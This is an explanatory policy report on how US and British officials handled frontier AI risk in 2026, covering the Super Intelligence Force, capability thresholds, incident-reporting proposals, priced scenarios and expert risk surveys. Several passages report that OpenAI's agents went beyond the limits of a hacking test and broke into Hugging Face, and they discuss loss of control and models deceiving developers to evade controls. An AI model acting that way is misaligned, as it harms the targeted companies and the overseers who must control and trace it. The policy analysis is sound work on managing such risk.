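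The public response came more from investigators than from safety agencies. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. At the end of the month an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident cannot have been its original cause.

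### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The Accord calls for internal checks, risk assessments and outside reviews of what the companies' models can do. Cyber attacks are among its main concerns. It appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows.

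Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on the subject, the role that Collins had found missing in 2023. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the Associated Press wrote in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its first announcement gave it no stated powers and no timetable. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it divided up the work:

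| Leader | Main post | Role on the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair, and joint leader of a working group on the Accord |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair, and critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility |

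The meeting formally set up the group for 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Counting from that day, its term ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton said Sacks would lead a risk study. The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology is to write a report on the same concerns, which NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists as cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The third item puts loss of control on the agenda, though the phrase could also cover a company's ordinary responsibility for its products.

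Michael's committee will develop ways for companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". This would address the summer's delays if companies cooperate. They may hesitate, because Ferguson sits on the same Force while his commission investigates some of them. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Airline pilots are more likely to report near misses to a body that cannot punish them, and AI companies' lawyers will probably reason similarly.

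What happened in June could also discourage companies from reporting. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on what they happen to hear about and miss what developers conceal. If a company expects a report of dangerous biological abilities to lead to an improvised ban, it might say nothing, and the government would lose time to prepare.

The Force discussed no new laws at its first meeting, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Clayton has said the group will consider existing law and what Congress might do. He compared the task to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. The comparison is limited because financial regulators can compel banks to provide data and hold capital, while the Accord depends on companies keeping their commitments.

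On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will target foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud. All three categories involve people misusing AI or interfering with it. An AI agent that breaks into a company during a test without being told to does not clearly fit any of them.

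### British ministers and the science department's register

British ministers have acknowledged loss of control more directly in writing, as Jarvis did when he mentioned the science department's AI risk register, but have announced fewer measures. The British arrangement has one practical advantage, which is that the department that keeps the AI register also runs AISI, so test results can reach the people who score the risk without passing between ministries. In the United States, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, the NSA sets the threshold for review, and the Force reports to the White House. Neither Jarvis nor Narayan disclosed how likely officials think a loss of control is, who would take charge of one, or what AISI result would change the score. The American process has at least produced a defined trigger, though it covers only hacking and is not public.

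### Which AI risk should come first

The June order covers hacking but not biology or loss of control. There is a good case for starting with hacking, because officials could see the evidence in real software, the agencies already existed, and defenders could fix many of the flaws within weeks. Even Sacks, who dismisses most warnings of AI catastrophe as the hypothetical fears of "doomers", conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

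Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that the same reasoning can make a government start too late on biological threats, because vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting new pathogens take much longer to prepare. For example, if a dangerous hacking model will arrive in three months and repairs take one month, officials can wait two months before they start. But if a dangerous biological model will arrive in two years and the defences take three, they are already a year late. Ranking these threats by how soon they will arrive would put hacking first, even though work on biological defences must begin sooner.

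They raise a similar concern about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government could get Fable withdrawn within hours because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't recall the copies even if the government asks it to.

The case for treating loss of control as a present danger became stronger in July. Before then, officials could reasonably object that the only evidence was theories and laboratory demonstrations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went outside the limits of their test and targeted a real company, and OpenAI didn't trace the attack to them until a week after it ended. Sceptics can answer that the agents were taking part in a hacking test, that OpenAI did regain control, and that the incident was nowhere near a catastrophe. These points are fair, but officials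 can still use the attack as a documented case for writing a scenario, as they would use a small outbreak or a near miss at a power station.

The Force's leaders give more weight to the danger of falling behind. In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said the goal was to "continue to win" and to do so responsibly. He argued that the United States has no "magical kill switch" that would also stop its adversaries. For safety, he wanted outside auditors to report to corporate boards, and he wanted the government to keep the ability to check the results itself.

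Kupor's argument is strongest against an American slowdown that other countries ignore. It is much weaker against measures that barely affect the pace of development, such as prompt incident reports, tests of companies' internal systems and plans for shutting down a runaway agent. Competition also makes a serious accident more damaging, since a developer that loses control of its most capable system may also lose its lead.

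## Which of these methods can be applied to AI

Officials have handled frontier AI case by case, while other fields work more systematically. Officials could instead set thresholds that trigger action, require companies to report incidents, have specialists write scenarios and estimate their cost, or ask experts to rank the risks. Only part of what each method needs is available for AI.

### Thresholds for what a model can do

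Astronomers issue a warning when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth passes 1%, while AI developers use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. The highest level in OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached this level. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that it had.

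Testers can measure an ability before anyone has misused it, so this method needs no record of past catastrophes. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, has proposed "if-then commitments", under which a company agrees in advance to shut down a model that shows a given dangerous ability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses his proposal and points out that nobody can anticipate every route to disaster. Any such threshold therefore covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for.

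A capability threshold also differs from the asteroid rule because it contains no probability. A test may show that a model can break into a power company, but the chance of an attack depends on who has access, what they want and how well the safeguards work. Officials therefore can't compare a Critical rating directly with a 5% chance of a pandemic.

OpenAI itself decided that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two bodies that may check such decisions, the company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both are part of the organisation that sells the model, whereas three separate centres calculated the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4.

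The company can also change the rule. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. A revision can make rules stricter, and OpenAI was adding monitoring that required about 20% more computing. But outsiders can trust a threshold more if the company can't rewrite it while a product is approaching it.

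Crossing the threshold led to stronger safeguards rather than a ban. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model that it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It planned to extend access to all approved customers of its security programme within weeks. The reason for the release was defensive, as OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. OpenAI had meanwhile held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Officials therefore cannot tell from a Critical rating whether a model will reach customers.

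Governments have also set thresholds. The US National Security Agency uses a secret hacking benchmark to decide which models the government reviews before release. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. The amount of computing is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it is only a rough measure of danger because developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount.

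On 30 November OpenAI proposed that leading developers adopt common thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that a developer would first have to show that people could monitor its system's behaviour well enough. Common rules would keep cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity can show that a model is improving, but not whether it will stay under control.

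A usable public threshold would need an outside body to do the measuring, a published procedure for changing the threshold, and a stated minimum response. Officials could still have some choice in how they respond, such as releasing a model only to defenders.

### Mandatory incident reports

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a reporting law based on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. His scheme has three phases:

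1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in this document counts as an incident.
2. **Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
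3. **Stronger defences.** The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and its records, and can require all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures.

A developer might claim that its model can't meaningfully help an amateur attack critical infrastructure. Under Ortega's definition of a reportable incident, if staff then found the model coaching someone to attack an electricity substation, they would have to report it even if the attack failed. Ortega thought this definition would be quicker to apply than one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which covers events that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Staff at an AI company may not know enough about water systems or power grids to judge what is plausible.

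Other industries already report near misses. In 2024 a US nuclear operator notified the regulator that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was coming. Nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of certain genetically engineered organisms.

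Ortega acknowledged that a developer could report fewer incidents by making fewer claims in its security case, so he suggested that the agency review each case before release. His plan covers only models released to the public. Unless lawmakers extended it to internal use, it would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The 24-hour reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident. For OpenAI, that would have been when it traced the attack to its own agents, a week after the attack ended.

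Lawmakers in Europe and two US states have passed weaker duties:

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |

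The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under the Californian law, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it may not count. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but not in tests designed to provoke such deception. The EU code is broader in one respect, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches that hurt nobody.

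#### Whether the comparison with other industries misleads

Ortega justified his comparison by the scale of possible harm. A nuclear accident, an air disaster or an escaped pathogen could kill thousands of people in a short time, and he thought AI systems might soon be able to do the same. Even if the death tolls were similar, AI would differ from these dangers in other ways. It has no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate, the technology changes within months, and the companies that sell the models know the most about them.

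The missing record makes it very hard to estimate a probability. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicines. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and mainly has to find out how often a drug causes it, whereas an AI regulator can't list all the events to count. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, partly because there are no comparable past events.

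Near misses could supply part of the missing record. If companies reported 20 unauthorised break-ins during 100,000 test runs of one generation of models, officials would have a rate of one in 5,000 to compare with the next generation's. The comparison would show a trend, which officials lack today, but not the probability of a catastrophe.

AI changes quickly, which makes old figures less useful and slow rule-making more dangerous. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, the US regulator began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. AI developers would have replaced their models several times in those five years. An agency overseeing AI could adopt the nuclear industry's reporting deadlines but write its rules faster.

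Nuclear operators and airlines, like AI companies, know their equipment better than their regulators do. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. AI companies' greater knowledge is therefore a reason to give officials access rather than a reason to reject the comparison. Nuclear power and aviation are good models for deciding who must report and who may inspect, but not for estimating how likely an AI disaster is.

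### Scenarios with a price attached

Planners who can't list every danger can at least shorten the list of those nobody has considered. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into events that have happened, events that people have imagined, and events that nobody has imagined yet. They propose a repeated exercise to move events from the last group into the second:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who acts and what happens at each stage.
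2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the figures into one estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the account and the new estimate.
6. It writes another account, and the process starts again.

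The agency could be part of government, an insurer or a non-profit organisation. Its accounts of disasters must be specific enough that underwriters all price the same event. A useful account also includes a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster, so that officials have something to act on.

The exercise has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers a description of a hypothetical attack, including its time and place, and asks mainly how much they would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues also want the probability, which is much harder to estimate for AI.

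The sum adds λ × ξ for every scenario, where λ (lambda) is the expected number of events a year and ξ (xi) is the average loss from one event. The following example uses invented figures:

| Invented scenario | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents disable a hospital network | 2% | $5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| An AI-assisted attack cuts off power to a region | 0.5% | $200 billion | $1 billion |
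| A developer loses control of a model for several weeks | 0.1% | $2 trillion | $2 billion |

The total is $3.1 billion a year. If past AI incidents had cost an average of $40 million a year, an analyst who used only the historical record would report about 1% of that total. If an analyst who gave some thought to the future noticed 25% of the imagined risk, they would still miss about $2.3 billion a year.

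Most of the total comes from the least certain number, the yearly chance of losing control. The total falls to $1.3 billion if the underwriters put that chance at 0.01% and rises to $21.1 billion if they put it at 1%. RAND's researchers faced the same difficulty when Congress asked them for a combined estimate of catastrophic risk.

The exercise can still help officials decide. Suppose a tested plan for shutting down a runaway model would cost $50 million a year and halve the loss in the third scenario. If that scenario had a 0.1% chance, the plan would save an average of $1 billion a year. Even at 0.01%, it would save $100 million, twice its cost, so officials could approve it without settling which probability is right.

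Carpenter and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that analysts who ignore imagined events will underestimate the risk, but it only compares those analysts' figure with the underwriters' figure, not with the true risk. The model also assumes that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If they all overestimate the same novel danger, more rounds will not correct the mistake. In a footnote, Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have imagined many disasters may instead become overconfident and underestimate those they haven't thought of.

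These methods have further limits when applied to AI. The basic model treats incidents as independent, but AI incidents may come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new way to attack. Scenario writers tend to imagine disasters like those they already know, while an AI system acting against its developers might do something the developers had not planned for. Malicious people could also learn from published scenarios, so some scenarios would have to stay secret, which makes them harder to check.

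#### The cost of imagining the worst

Detailed stories of disaster can frighten officials into banning something useful. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "red line event" for a scenario whose estimated harm is so great that a regulator would forbid or delay a technology. If the estimate is too high, people lose the technology's benefits, which might include new medicines or better defences against hackers. US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 cut off hundreds of millions of users over a weakness that the company called minor.

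Separating the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who judge how likely they are is meant to prevent this. Writers have reason to make a scenario vivid, but underwriters can still give it a probability close to zero. For Britain's risk register, the same department does both jobs, although outside experts challenge the result. Separation fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, a case Carpenter and colleagues include in their model. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible rules because of an imagined end of the world, since a realistic scenario must include people's attempts to respond.

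Nobody appears to have run the full exercise for frontier AI, so its value is unproven. Officials could run a small, cheap trial by giving the same five accounts to two groups of underwriters and comparing their answers. If the answers differed a hundredfold, the combined total would be of little use for budgets, but the accounts could still show where plans were missing.

### Ranking AI risks by expert opinion

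For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once assuming that nobody took new precautions, and again assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

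| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Models with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyber attacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic precautions, the chance fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competition, but it stayed above 5% for every risk.

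A 21.5% chance over five years would put dangerous capabilities in the same cell of the UK register as a pandemic, with 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, but there are good reasons not to take the estimate literally. The experts study AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. Some volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. The risks also overlap, since an AI-designed weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Treating 18 risks of 10% as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that combined chance, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

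The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. One expert may have pictured an expensive computer failure and another a pandemic, but both would have put their points in the same category.

The order of the top five AI risks means little, because their average scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale and the plausible ranges for the chance of catastrophe overlap heavily. The study is stronger evidence that experts worry about several AI risks than that any one of them should come first.

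#### What forecasting panels say

Forecasting tournaments give much lower figures for AI, partly because they ask about much worse events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Saeri and colleagues use for comparison, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Its participants put the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournament also covered other dangers, and compared experts in each field with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. Their median estimates for the period to 2100 were roughly:

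| Cause of the catastrophe | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| An engineered pathogen | 1% | 3% |

The two groups even ranked the risks differently, with nuclear weapons first for the superforecasters and AI first in the experts' estimates. The superforecasters had better records on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody knows how well that skill extends to forecasts for 2100. The estimates also predate the release of ChatGPT, so officials would need new ones to base a budget on.

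#### Whether catastrophes crowd out present harms

Some critics say that attention to AI catastrophes distracts people from existing harms, such as fraud and discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in 2025 in survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This finding is reassuring about public opinion but less relevant to a ministry with ten analysts, where a person assigned to one subject can't work on another.

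Ranking by severity can push everyday problems down the list. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth when experts named the risks that most concerned them, but only 20th by severity. The top five still include false information and the concentration of power, which many people consider problems already. Instead of ranking all risks together, a government could keep separate lists, as Britain does for acute and chronic risks.

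Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work, and governments need to know that as well as how dangerous each risk is to set a budget. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of catastrophe and another has a 10% chance, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. If $10 million would cut the larger risk by 0.1 percentage points and the smaller one by 1 percentage point, the money should go to the smaller risk first.
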